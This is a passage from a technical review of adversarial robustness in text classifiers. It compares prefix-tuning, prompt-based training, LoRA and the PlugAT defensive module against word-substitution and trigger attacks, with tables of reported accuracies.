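| OPT, 2.7 billion weights | 16.5% | 16.8% |

The attack was weak against the OPT models, which could hide a difference between the training methods. But it was strong against T5, and the two success rates were still within half a point of each other. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA did better than full fine-tuning against several attacks that poison the training data, though these are a different threat from edited test inputs.

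### Few-shot prompting, where nothing stays frozen

Research on "prompt-based" classifiers often uses ordinary words as prompts and updates the whole model in training, so it is not always evidence about small modules. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Verma and colleagues, 2023) does both in all the methods it studies. It tests what happens when a model has few labelled examples, not what happens when its weights are frozen.

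Their prompts turn classification into filling a blank. After a review, for instance, the input continues with "It was" and a blank, and the model learns to fill it with "great" for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one. Nookala and colleagues compared three such methods with two kinds of conventional fine-tuning, which add a new classification layer:

- Full fine-tuning uses the complete training set.
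- Few-shot fine-tuning uses only 64 labelled examples per class, as do the prompt methods.
- LM-BFF uses a prompt and also puts a labelled example of each class into the input.
- PET trains several models with different prompts and combines their predictions.
- iPET adds unlabelled texts, which earlier versions of the model label for later ones.

The model was ALBERT-xxlarge, with 235 million weights. For the attacked texts they used AdvGLUE, a static adversarial set for the GLUE tasks that contains word-level and sentence-level changes and some examples written by people. Human checkers had removed changes that made the original label wrong. The averages over six tasks were:

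| Method | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues measure robustness by the relative drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial text. By this measure, using a single prompt is slightly worse than full fine-tuning, but using several prompts or extra unlabelled text is better. Full fine-tuning still had the highest average accuracy on AdvGLUE. Few-shot fine-tuning had the smallest drop mostly because its accuracy on clean text was so low, and a classifier that guessed at random would show no drop.

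Few-shot fine-tuning and LM-BFF used the same number of labelled examples, but only fine-tuning adds a new classification layer, so comparing them gives some evidence about that layer's effect. LM-BFF scored 15 points higher on ordinary text but only 0.4 points higher on AdvGLUE. The comparison is imperfect because LM-BFF also has extra examples in its input and because AdvGLUE is a static set.

The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the training method. Under LM-BFF, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% on the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE and BERT-large scored 29.9%, although the two models are about the same size. The five training methods differed by less than 13 points on the same task. A difference between results for adapters in BERT and prefixes in GPT-2 could therefore come from the pretrained models rather than the modules.

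### Training the whole model through a prompt

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) used the full training sets and live attacks in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. Their method also trains every weight, but it differs from ordinary fine-tuning in the output.

The usual RoBERTa classifier passes the vector of a special first token through a new two-layer head, whose weights start at random. Raman and colleagues instead add a template such as "The category of this news is" followed by a blank, and use the model's pretrained output layer to score "politics", "business", "sports" and "technology" as answers. They use four templates, average the scores for each class, and choose the class with the highest average.

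They also combined both kinds of output with adversarial training, which took one gradient step on the embeddings of the input and left the template's embeddings alone. They attacked RoBERTa-base on 1,000 test texts per dataset and averaged three training runs. Accuracy under TextFooler was as follows. (BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and DBPedia of texts in 14 topics.)

| Dataset | New head | New head, adversarial training | Prompt | Prompt, adversarial training |
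|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40.2% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| AG News | 42.9% | 47.7% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| BoolQ | 28.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 52.2% |
| DBPedia | 43.8% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| MRPC | 41.5% | 42.1% | 44.8% | 46.6% |

The prompt without adversarial training was more robust than the new head with adversarial training on all five datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changed except on BoolQ, where the prompt raised accuracy from 80.6% to 82.0%. The pattern was the same for misspellings. On SST-2, accuracy under a misspelling attack was 45.2% with the new head, 49.3% with the new head and adversarial training, 50.5% with the prompt, and 54.9% with the prompt and adversarial training. Under TextFooler, a stronger version of FreeLB with ten gradient steps did no better than the one-step training.

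Raman and colleagues let the attacks change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% elsewhere. This partly explains why even their undefended SST-2 model scored far above the 6.6% that Wang and Lin measured for BERT. Some successful attacks also damaged the texts. Graduate students answered 85% of the original BoolQ examples correctly, but only 74% of the versions altered by TextFooler that fooled the adversarially trained prompt model.

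Replacing the head accounts for only part of the gain. With one template instead of four, accuracy under TextFooler was 35.9% on BoolQ and 48.6% on AG News. On BoolQ, about half of the improvement over the new head came from averaging several templates, and a single template did worse than adversarial training with a new head (39.0%). With GPT-2 on AG News, the prompt also did worse than the adversarially trained head (31.4% against 39.6%).

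To find the cause, Raman and colleagues built versions of the classifier intermediate between the two designs. The new head in RoBERTa has a dense layer of 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, followed by a small projection with 768 weights per class. They removed the dense layer in some versions, and in others they fitted the projection to the frozen model's features before training the whole model, so that the projection did not start from random weights.

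| Output, with accuracy under TextFooler | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Random dense layer and random projection | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Random dense layer, fitted projection | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Random projection only | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Fitted projection only | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Pretrained output layer, read at the first token | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Pretrained output layer with one template | 35.9% | 48.6% |

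The large random layer seems to cause most of the harm. All four versions without it scored within about two points of one another on each dataset, so using a prompt or keeping a small random projection made little difference. Following work on image classifiers, Raman and colleagues attribute the harm to the error signal, which early in training passes through random weights before it reaches the pretrained layers and distorts the features there.

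They also credit the match between filling in a blank and the model's pretraining task. When they started from a RoBERTa with no pretraining, the prompt lost its advantage, with 11.7% on BoolQ against 14.8% for the new head. This result fits both explanations, however, because a model without pretraining also has no useful features for a random head to distort.

The meaning of the answer words was unimportant. When Raman and colleagues replaced them with names such as "jack" and "ruby", accuracy under TextFooler stayed within about a point of its original value, at 42.1% on BoolQ and 50.3% on AG News.

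### Frozen weights or no new head

If a randomly initialized classification layer harms robustness by distorting pretrained weights, freezing those weights should prevent some of the harm. This could reconcile the results for adapters and prefixes. Both of Han and colleagues' classifiers had a new classification layer, so freezing could protect the pretrained weights from it. Yang and Liu's prefix-tuned GPT-2 predicts the label as a word through its own output layer, so freezing could only limit what the model learned. Their fully trained model presumably used the same output layer. If it had a new classification layer instead, prefix-tuning was less robust despite having both supposed advantages, frozen weights and no randomly initialized layer.

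BERT's usual classifier adds only a small projection, and in RoBERTa a random projection did about as well as a fitted one. A new head may therefore have done little damage in Han and colleagues' experiment, which would make the frozen weights or the training settings the more likely cause of their result.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the classification head separately on OPT models of six sizes. At 125 million weights, their attack succeeded 31.5% of the time against models with a classification head and 23.0% of the time against models that generated the label. At 350 million, the figures were 27.4% and 19.2%. From 1.3 billion weights upwards, the difference was at most 1.5 percentage points. They argue that a classification head makes it easier for this attack to find a damaging direction. If so, the difference is partly a feature of the attack. The small models, where the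 difference was largest, are the closest in size to BERT and RoBERTa-base, which most work on adversarially trained modules uses.

Alderete and colleagues varied both factors together in a decoder with 400 million weights. They tested it on a fixed set of synthetic prompts, many of them rewritten to disguise harmful requests or to make harmless ones look suspicious. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on this set.

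| Accuracy on synthetic prompts | New head | Generated label |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.5% | 57.7% |

Generating the label instead of using a classification head raised the score by 1.2 points with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Freezing the weights lowered it by 2 points with either output. If freezing helped mainly by protecting the model from a randomly initialized head, LoRA should have compared better with full fine-tuning when there was a head, but the gap was the same. However, all four scores are close to chance, and they come from the customary learning rates, which had put LoRA at a disadvantage on ordinary prompts. The test also used rewritten requests, which are a different kind of attack from word substitution.

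At least in models of RoBERTa's size, there is better evidence that the output head affects robustness than that freezing does, because Raman and colleagues changed the output while training all the weights in every version. A fair test of an adversarially trained prefix or soft prompt should therefore compare it with a fully trained model that has the same kind of output. If the fully trained model has a large new head instead, the prefix or soft prompt could be more robust because of its output layer, whether or not freezing the weights helped.

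## Adversarial training of prefixes and soft prompts

Yang and Liu also trained prefixes adversarially and compared the results with those from adversarially training all the weights in the same model. On SST-2, the fully trained model withstood attacks much better at the same clean accuracy. Their other experiments suggest that the small size of the prefix explains only part of this difference.

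### Training a prefix on perturbed embeddings

The model, GPT-2 medium, is a decoder, in which each position can attend only to the positions before it. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, every position can attend to every other, so results for one kind of model may not hold for the other. The input consists of a prefix of length 10, the text, a fixed question describing the task, and a marker for the start of the answer. The model predicts the label as the next word.

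For adversarial training, they used PGD to perturb the embeddings of the text but not the question, and trained the prefix to predict the correct label despite the perturbation. The radius ε was 5, and the attack took 10 steps of length 1.25. Those steps can cover a distance of 12.5, so the perturbation can easily reach the full radius. It probably could not reach the full radius with the settings Wang and Lin used to test PGD on full models.

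Yang and Liu applied the radius in two ways. The sentence-level version treats the shifts to all tokens as one vector, whose length can be at most 5. The word-level version applies that limit to each token separately, so a text of 16 tokens can move by up to 5 × √16 = 20 in total, four times as far.

The two versions gave similar results on SST-2, with accuracy under attack differing by at most about four points. The paper's tables label the versions inconsistently. One appendix table lists as word-level the scores that another lists as sentence-level, and the main table seems to pair the undefended scores of one version with the defended scores of the other. This inconsistency doesn't affect the comparison with full fine-tuning, because the prefix's accuracy is lower by far more than four points under most attacks.

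### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Yang and Liu used the same radius, step length and number of steps to train all of GPT-2's weights. Accuracy on SST-2 was as follows:

| Adversarial training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 3 epochs | 93.6% | 48.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Prefix, 20 epochs | 89.5% | 32.0% | 17.4% | 43.3% | 27.4% | 8.6% |
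| Prefix, 100 epochs | 93.7% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 27.5% | 9.0% |

After 100 epochs, the adversarially trained prefix was less accurate than the adversarially trained full model by 18 points under PWWS, 25 under VIPER and 17 under TextBugger. Part of the gap under PWWS and TextBugger existed before adversarial training, when the prefix already trailed full fine-tuning by 8 or 9 points. Adversarial training also helped the prefix less, raising its accuracy by 14 points under PWWS and 6 under VIPER, compared with 24 and 29 for the full model. Under PWWS, the adversarially trained prefix was only 6 points more accurate than a fully fine-tuned model with no defence.

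Neither kind of training protected against universal triggers, and the full model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 14.2%. PGD cannot add tokens, so the model never trains on anything like a trigger. In Tamber and colleagues' rerankers, stronger training against shifted embeddings or swapped tokens was sometimes associated with lower robustness to inserted content.

The difference in training length makes the comparison harder to interpret. Yang and Liu stopped full training early, after three epochs, while the prefix needed many more epochs to learn the task. Long training seems to harm robustness. Between 20 and 100 epochs, the prefix's accuracy fell from 17.4% to 8.2% under VIPER and from 43.3% to 33.1% under SCPN, while its clean accuracy rose by four points. The results at 100 epochs may therefore make the prefix look less robust than it could be. Still, the prefix was less robust than the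 full model even when training stopped early. The better of the two versions at 20 epochs scored 34.7% under PWWS and 22.4% under VIPER, about 14 and 11 points below the full model, and its clean accuracy was almost three points lower.

Yang and Liu ran this comparison on one dataset with one form of adversarial training, and say they lacked time for more. They also used the same initial learning rate, 5e-5, for both methods. In Alderete and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, the choice of learning rate shifted the results by about two points, far less than the gaps Yang and Liu found. PlugAT, a defensive prefix added to an already trained classifier, gave the opposite result to Yang and Liu's.

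### Results on AG News and SNLI

On the other two datasets, Yang and Liu compared the adversarially trained prefix only with an ordinary one. These are the scores for the version they label word-level:

| Dataset and training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 86.4% | 43.0% | 24.6% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| AG News, adversarial | 89.5% | 50.9% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
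| SNLI, ordinary | 72.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| SNLI, adversarial | 77.2% | 27.4% | 28.6% | 46.8% | 34.9% | 35.8% |

Most of these scores rose, but so did clean accuracy, and attack success rates, which account for clean accuracy, did not always fall. On AG News, PWWS succeeded about 50% of the time against the ordinary prefix and 43% against the adversarially trained one. On SNLI, its success rate was 65% against both, and TextBugger's was 55% against both. Adversarial training made the prefix better at SNLI in general, but the attacks still flipped the same share of its correct answers.

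The gain against triggers on AG News also depends on which version is used. With the sentence-level version, accuracy under the trigger attack was 38.1%, lower than the ordinary prefix's 52.2%.

Adversarial training was much slower. On SST-2, 100 epochs took about 6 GPU hours with ordinary prefix-tuning and 30 with adversarial training. On SNLI, which has 550,152 training examples, 25 epochs took 23 GPU hours with ordinary prefix-tuning and 267 with adversarial training. Freezing the model does not speed up the attack's ten steps. Yang and Liu consider the added training time the main reason not to use the method.

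### Whether prefixes are hard to optimise

Yang and Liu again put the weak results down to the difficulty of optimising so few parameters. Their main evidence comes from a second form of adversarial training, which failed. It keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered text and adds a penalty if a perturbation changes the prediction:

min_φ E [ L(f_φ(X), y) + max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} β · KL( f_φ(X) ‖ f_φ(X + δ) ) ]

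The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, clean accuracy on the SST-2 development set stayed at zero for 15 epochs, rose to about 27% at epoch 17, and was back at zero by epoch 19. With β = 4, it was zero for all 20 epochs.

Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so an accuracy of zero suggests that the model was producing neither label word, rather than confusing positive with negative. One possible cause is the penalty, which is smallest when the prediction never changes. A prefix can achieve this by making the model ignore the text.

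Because of these failures, Yang and Liu left out several other forms of adversarial training, including FreeLB and a synonym-based method, on the grounds that most of them rely on such a penalty. This reason doesn't obviously apply to FreeLB, whose objective uses only the ordinary loss in Zhu and colleagues' formulation, so FreeLB might have worked for a prefix.

The runs that worked show little sign of poor optimisation. After 20 epochs of adversarial training, the training loss was about 0.06. Ordinary prefix-tuning reached the same loss in 100 epochs, which took about as long. Adversarial training also needed fewer epochs to reach a given clean accuracy. More training made the prefix less robust, whereas if it had been stuck at a poor solution, its robustness should have stayed the same or improved. This looks more like overfitting, either to the training texts or to the kind of perturbation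 used in training.

### Training on rewritten text

If the perturbations are the problem, training on real edits should help. Yang and Liu attacked each training batch of SST-2 with PWWS, VIPER or SCPN and added the altered texts to the training data. They then tested every prefix against all the attacks:

| Attack used in training | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
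| PWWS | 20 | 87.2% | 48.1% | 42.1% | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| PWWS | 50 | 86.8% | 55.1% | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.4% |
| PWWS | 100 | 91.2% | 56.6% | 23.0% | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| VIPER | 20 | 82.6% | 38.9% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 37.5% |
| VIPER | 50 | 90.1% | 36.0% | 63.6% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| VIPER | 100 | 93.6% | 25.5% | 52.2% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| SCPN | 20 | 72.3% | 41.4% | 40.1% | 54.6% | 42.2% |
| SCPN | 50 | 87.6% | 34.3% | 43.3% | 62.9% | 35.0% |
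| SCPN | 100 | 89.1% | 28.5% | 39.3% | 59.9% | 23.4% |

Protection against the attack used in training rose between 20 and 50 epochs in all three cases. It kept rising with PWWS but fell somewhat by epoch 100 with VIPER and SCPN. Protection against the other attacks mostly shrank as training continued. A prefix trained on PWWS texts lost almost half its accuracy under VIPER between 20 and 100 epochs, and one trained on look-alike characters lost 13 points under PWWS. Yang and Liu suggest that the prefix overfits to one type of edit.

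TextBugger is a partial exception. Its score hardly changed during training on PWWS, probably because TextBugger also substitutes words. Even after 100 epochs, every prefix in the table was more robust than the ordinary prefix to all four attacks. Triggers are missing from the table because training on rewritten text gave little protection against them. The best accuracy against triggers was 21.0%, after 50 epochs of training on VIPER, and it had fallen to 5.2% by epoch 100.

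After 20 epochs, the models had broad protection but poor clean accuracy, particularly when trained on paraphrases (72.3%). Paraphrases may be weak training material more generally. When Tamber and colleagues trained text-scoring models on paraphrases, more intense training brought only weak and inconsistent gains and could make rerankers easier to fool with simple edits.

These results are evidence against the idea that a prefix is too small to be robust. After 20 epochs on PWWS texts, the prefix roughly matched the adversarially trained full model under PWWS, SCPN and TextBugger and beat it by 9 points under VIPER. After 100 epochs, it scored 56.6% under PWWS, compared with 48.4% for the full model. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 87.2% after 20 epochs and 91.2% after 100, compared with 93.6% for the full model. The prefix also had the advantage of training on real edits, and Yang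 and Liu did not train the full model on the same texts. The full model might gain even more from them, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

Rewriting text is even slower than perturbing embeddings. On SST-2, the smallest of the three datasets, 100 epochs took about 138 GPU hours with PWWS and 476 (almost 20 days) with SCPN.

### Correcting the model's activations at test time

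Yang and Liu's own proposal avoids adversarial training. It leaves the trained prefix unchanged and corrects the model during classification. An attack changes the vectors inside the model, so the method adjusts the vector at the answer marker's position, from which the model predicts the label. The adjustment aims to return this vector to where it would be for a text that the model classifies correctly.

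1. Run the training texts through the model with the finished prefix. For every text that the model classifies correctly, record the vector at the answer position in each layer.
2. In each layer, subtract the average of the recorded vectors and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. Keep the first p directions and build a matrix Q that projects any vector onto the space they span.
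3. When a batch of test texts arrives, add a second prefix to the first. It starts at zero, as Yang and Liu note in their own summary of the work, so at first it changes nothing.
4. Measure how far the test texts' vectors lie outside the space from step 2, and adjust the second prefix by gradient descent to reduce this distance. After 5 or 10 steps, let the model predict the labels.

The loss in step 4 is

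Σ_j ‖H_j (I − Q_j)‖

where H_j contains the answer-position vectors of the batch in layer j, one per row, and I is the identity matrix. For batches of more than one text, they first subtract the batch's average vector. As an example, take a vector with two numbers, (3, 1), and suppose PCA kept the single direction (0.8, 0.6). The projection is (2.4, 1.8), which leaves (0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1. The second prefix tries to shrink this remainder. It needs no label and no knowledge of whether anyone altered the text.

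Yang and Liu apply the correction only to the three lowest of the 24 layers. On the SST-2 development set, correcting low layers worked better than correcting high ones, which they attribute to errors that build up from layer to layer. The projection matrices for these three layers take up 12 MB, about six times as much as the prefix but far less than a copy of the model.

With the second prefix, accuracy was as follows:

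| Dataset and original prefix | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 92.6% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 58.5% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| SST-2, adversarial | 93.8% | 57.6% | 43.6% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 91.1% |
| AG News, ordinary | 86.5% | 53.9% | 24.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 76.5% |
| AG News, adversarial | 90.3% | 56.5% | 31.3% | 48.0% | 54.7% | 87.3% |
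| SNLI, ordinary | 72.7% | 34.7% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| SNLI, adversarial | 77.7% | 33.9% | 34.0% | 46.9% | 38.2% | 76.2% |

On SST-2, an ordinary prefix with this correction scored higher than the adversarially trained full model under all five attacks and lost only one point of clean accuracy. The correction increased the time to classify the SST-2 test set from 0.3 minutes to 1.0, plus a minute of preparation, but preparation for SNLI took 12 hours.

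Yang and Liu loosely interpret how it works. In their examples of rewritten texts, the corrected model's final layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the positions, somewhat like a model that averages the words and ignores their order, so one damaged word has less influence. When the text contains a trigger, the corrected model gives most weight to the word that matters, such as "filler" in "it's just filler". They warn that attention does not reliably show what a model uses.

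### Whether the attacks targeted the corrected model

Yang and Liu most likely made the altered texts against the original prefix and then passed them to the corrected model, so the scores probably don't measure protection against a live attacker, who would search for texts that fool the corrected model. Their description of the tests suggests this, since they build mixed test sets by joining already attacked copies of the test set and choose the correction's learning rate and number of steps on attacked development texts. One minute for the SST-2 test set is also much too short for a live search, which would have to tune the second prefix again at every query.

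In that case, the texts form a static adversarial set for the corrected model, and almost any change to the model could flip some of the predictions back.

The scores are consistent with this. Guessing is right 50% of the time on SST-2 and 33% on SNLI. With the ordinary prefix, the corrected model scored between 45% and 59% on rewritten SST-2 texts and between 34% and 43% on rewritten SNLI texts. A defence that scrambled the predictions for altered texts would do about as well. The scores with the adversarially trained prefix are a little higher on SST-2. On AG News, where guessing is right 25% of the time, the scores are mostly well above chance, but the gain over the undefended prefix is smaller, and under VIPER it is almost zero for the ordinary prefix.

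Against triggers, accuracy was 86% on SST-2 and 71% on SNLI. Scrambling can't explain accuracies so far above chance, so the second prefix must be restoring the right answer. But the trigger was a fixed string of three tokens, and an attacker who searched for a new one against the corrected model might succeed.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined recent defences for image classifiers that also optimise something at test time. Under carefully designed attacks, none was significantly better than a static defence, and some made the underlying model weaker. The same could be true of the second prefix. A direct test would be to run PWWS on the corrected model, tuning the second prefix afresh for each query. This would be slow but not difficult, because PWWS needs only the model's confidence scores and the attacker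 would not have to know about the defence.

In the main results, Yang and Liu also tuned the correction's settings for each attack, an advantage it would lack in practice. They then tested a more realistic case, with one text at a time, fixed settings chosen on trigger-attacked development texts, and test sets that mixed two kinds of text. On an equal mix of clean and TextBugger texts from SST-2, the adversarially trained prefix scored 60.7% alone and 69.7% with the correction. It would have scored 74.7% with settings tuned separately for each half, so about a third of that 14-point gain depended on knowing which attack to expect.

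Classifying one text at a time also lowered the ordinary prefix's accuracy under triggers on SST-2, from 85.7% to 73.1%, because there was no batch average to subtract. When Yang and Liu instead subtracted an average computed in advance on the training texts, accuracy recovered to 87.9%.

### Perturbations that make prompt tuning more stable

Adversarial training also has uses besides defending against attacks. Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023), in *PTP*, used it to stabilize prompt tuning, whose results depend heavily on the random seed. With RoBERTa-large, the variance of scores over five runs on RTE was 1.45 for prompt tuning and 0.12 for full fine-tuning. They plotted the loss around a trained prompt and found sharp peaks, so a slight shift in the input embeddings could raise the loss a great deal.

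Their remedy is to train on each batch twice. The first update uses the original texts and the second uses perturbed copies with the same labels. They tried four kinds of perturbation:

- Gaussian noise on a few randomly chosen word embeddings.
- Masking, which replaces randomly chosen tokens with BERT's mask token.
- PGD on the embeddings.
- A2T, a word substitution attack that checks similarity with a small, fast language model.

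In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues froze BERT-large and RoBERTa-large and trained prompt vectors at every layer, so the module is effectively a prefix. They measured accuracy on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. With BERT-large, PGD raised the average score by 1.94 points. Noise raised it by about 1.7 points and masking by about 1.5, so most of the benefit doesn't require an adversary. A2T also doubles the number of updates but added less than half a point, so the extra training alone can't explain the larger gains.

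All four perturbations also reduced the variance between runs. Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment with only 32 training examples per task, in which PGD improved the average by 2.34 points. They trained the language model along with the prompt in that experiment, so the result isn't evidence about frozen models.

They did not test any of these classifiers against attacks. They wanted to improve ordinary performance rather than "adversarial robustness", and chose the perturbations for that purpose. On COPA, a small commonsense task, large PGD steps lowered accuracy. Perturbations small enough to help on clean text may do little against word substitution, as with FreeLB on full models. A smoother loss around the original embeddings may still make a classifier more robust, and attacking classifiers that use these prompts would show whether it does.

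The work adds to the evidence that prefixes are not, in general, too hard to train on perturbed embeddings. Prefixes in frozen encoders trained without difficulty on PGD perturbations and became more accurate and more stable, and Yang and Liu's prefix in GPT-2 also gained clean accuracy. Comparisons of this kind are worth repeating because results vary between seeds, although the seed alone is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those between Yang and Liu's prefix and their full model.

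### Adversarial prompt tuning for image classifiers

More recent work on adversarially trained prompts mostly concerns image classifiers. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposed a method for CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, and classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. The method replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors and trains them on perturbed images. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) builds on this approach and assumes an attacker who changes the pixels within a fixed budget.

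CLIP is easier to study than a text classifier because the same attack can be used in training and testing. The prompt also has a different role in CLIP, where it changes the class descriptions in the text encoder while the altered picture passes through the image encoder. In a text classifier, the prompt and the altered words go through the same layers, so the prompt can influence how the model processes those words. Results with CLIP are therefore weak evidence of how robust an adversarially trained text classifier would be.

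Results from image models suggest that a larger prompt adds at most a few points of robustness. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) varied the prompt's length on DTD, a dataset of textures. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 57.5% with two vectors, 57.6% with four, 60.2% with six and 59.2% with eight. *MoAPT* (2025) trained a mixture of prompts instead of one. Averaged over 11 datasets, this raised accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points with full training data and by 0.7 points with 16 examples per class. If prefixes in text classifiers behave similarly, making them longer would not close a gap of 17 to 25 points, and changing the training texts would be a better first step.

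## PlugAT: a defensive prefix added to a finished classifier

Yang and Liu trained their prefix for the task and the defence together. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) starts with a BERT-base classifier that already performs the task, freezes it, and trains a prefix-like module only to make it more robust. A company could add this protection to a classifier already in use without retraining it. In most of the paper's tests, the module did slightly better than adversarial training of all the weights, the opposite of Yang and Liu's result.

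### Two sets of added vectors

The module combines a soft prompt with a prefix. The soft prompt, which Zheng and colleagues call the input plugin, consists of five trainable vectors placed before the word embeddings. BERT's layers process these vectors as if they were words, so their effect on later layers depends on weights that stay frozen during training.

The prefix, or attention plugin, adds 35 vectors at each of BERT's 12 attention layers. Each layer drops the previous layer's 35 vectors and receives its own, so training can set each layer's vectors independently. At every layer, a word can therefore attend to the other words, the five input vectors as processed so far, and that layer's 35 vectors.

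Li and Liang had argued that vectors at the input alone are less expressive than vectors at every layer, because their influence must travel through the whole network and there are fewer numbers to train. Zheng and colleagues found, as others had, that a prefix is hard to optimise. They still kept some input vectors because they think these make training more stable by giving every layer some shared information. They also generate the layer vectors with a small two-layer network instead of training them directly.

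### The training loop

PlugAT uses the module-only form of adversarial training on embeddings. For each batch, training runs as follows:

1. Add random noise with a length of at most 0.05 to the word embeddings.
2. Run the text through the frozen classifier with the module attached, and move the perturbation by 0.03 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If it is now longer than 0.1, shrink it to 0.1.
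3. Check whether training on the perturbed text would harm the classifier on the original. If so, go back to the previous perturbation and skip to step 5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, for a total of two steps.
5. Update the module to lower the loss on the perturbed text.

Zheng and colleagues also follow FreeLB in saving computation by training the module with the same passes that build the perturbation. They train for up to ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5.

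The perturbations are small. The noise and the two steps add up to at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.11, so the bound of 0.1 barely restricts them. Yang and Liu allowed perturbations up to length 5, although lengths in different models are not directly comparable.

### The rule for rejecting perturbations

Training on a perturbed text can make the classifier worse on the original. Zheng and colleagues call this forgetting, and the check in step 3 is meant to predict it. Dong and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the loss of pretrained features.

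Let g be the gradient of the loss on the original text with respect to the trainable parameters, and g′ the gradient on the perturbed text. One update on the perturbed text changes the parameters by −τg′, where τ is the learning rate. The loss on the original text then changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −τ (g · g′)

The update also helps with the original text if the dot product is positive, but does harm if it is negative. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with PlugAT, derives the same formula and uses it to detect overfitting.

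For example, suppose a module has two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradient is g = (2, 1) on the original text and g′ = (−1, 3) on the perturbed text. The gradients have opposite signs for the first parameter, but their dot product is −2 + 3 = 1. The update therefore lowers the loss on the original text by about 0.1, and the perturbation passes. If g′ = (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the loss on the original text rises by about 0.1 and the rule rejects the perturbation. The text stays in training, and the module learns from the last perturbation that passed, or from the random noise if the first step failed.

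Zheng and colleagues derive this rule from influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a fully trained model. The full estimate is −gᵀH⁻¹g′, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They leave H out, citing earlier work that found it unnecessary. Including H could, in principle, reverse the decision. If the loss in the first case above curved ten times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, the estimate would change from −1 to +1.7, and the rule would reject the perturbation. The plain dot product is still the right quantity for estimating the immediate effect of one small update.

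Another shortcut may matter more. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues calculate the gradients only for "the last linear layer", probably the classifier's output layer, which turns a text's final vector h into a score for each class. If so, the rule would test the effect of updating a layer that stays frozen.

The test would also reduce to something simpler. The gradient for an output layer is the product of h and the error e, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. The dot product of two such gradients is

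g · g′ = (e · e′)(h · h′)

Both versions of the text have the same label, so both errors are negative for the correct class and positive for the others, and e · e′ cannot be negative. The rule would then reject a perturbation only if h · h′ is negative, meaning the perturbation has turned the text's final vector by more than 90 degrees. Including the layer's bias terms makes rejection even rarer. Such small perturbations may seldom turn the vector that far, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the rule rejected one.

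### Results on film reviews

Zheng and colleagues tested PlugAT on the SST-2 development set and 1,000 IMDB reviews. They ran the attacks live against each defended model, so the scores are stronger evidence than Yang and Liu's results for their test-time correction. The baselines include TAVAT, a variant of embedding-space training that limits the perturbation of each token separately.

| Dataset and training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
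|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 92.5% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 26.3% |
| SST-2, PGD | 92.9% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 43.4% |
| SST-2, FreeLB | 93.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 42.4% |
| SST-2, TAVAT | 93.1% | 13.5% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| SST-2, InfoBERT | 92.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| SST-2, PlugAT | 92.6% | 20.8% | 15.6% | 41.8% |
| IMDB, ordinary | 94.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 25.8% |
| IMDB, PGD | 94.6% | 34.5% | 28.6% | 43.5% |
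| IMDB, FreeLB | 94.7% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 36.0% |
| IMDB, TAVAT | 94.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| IMDB, InfoBERT | 95.2% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 43.6% |
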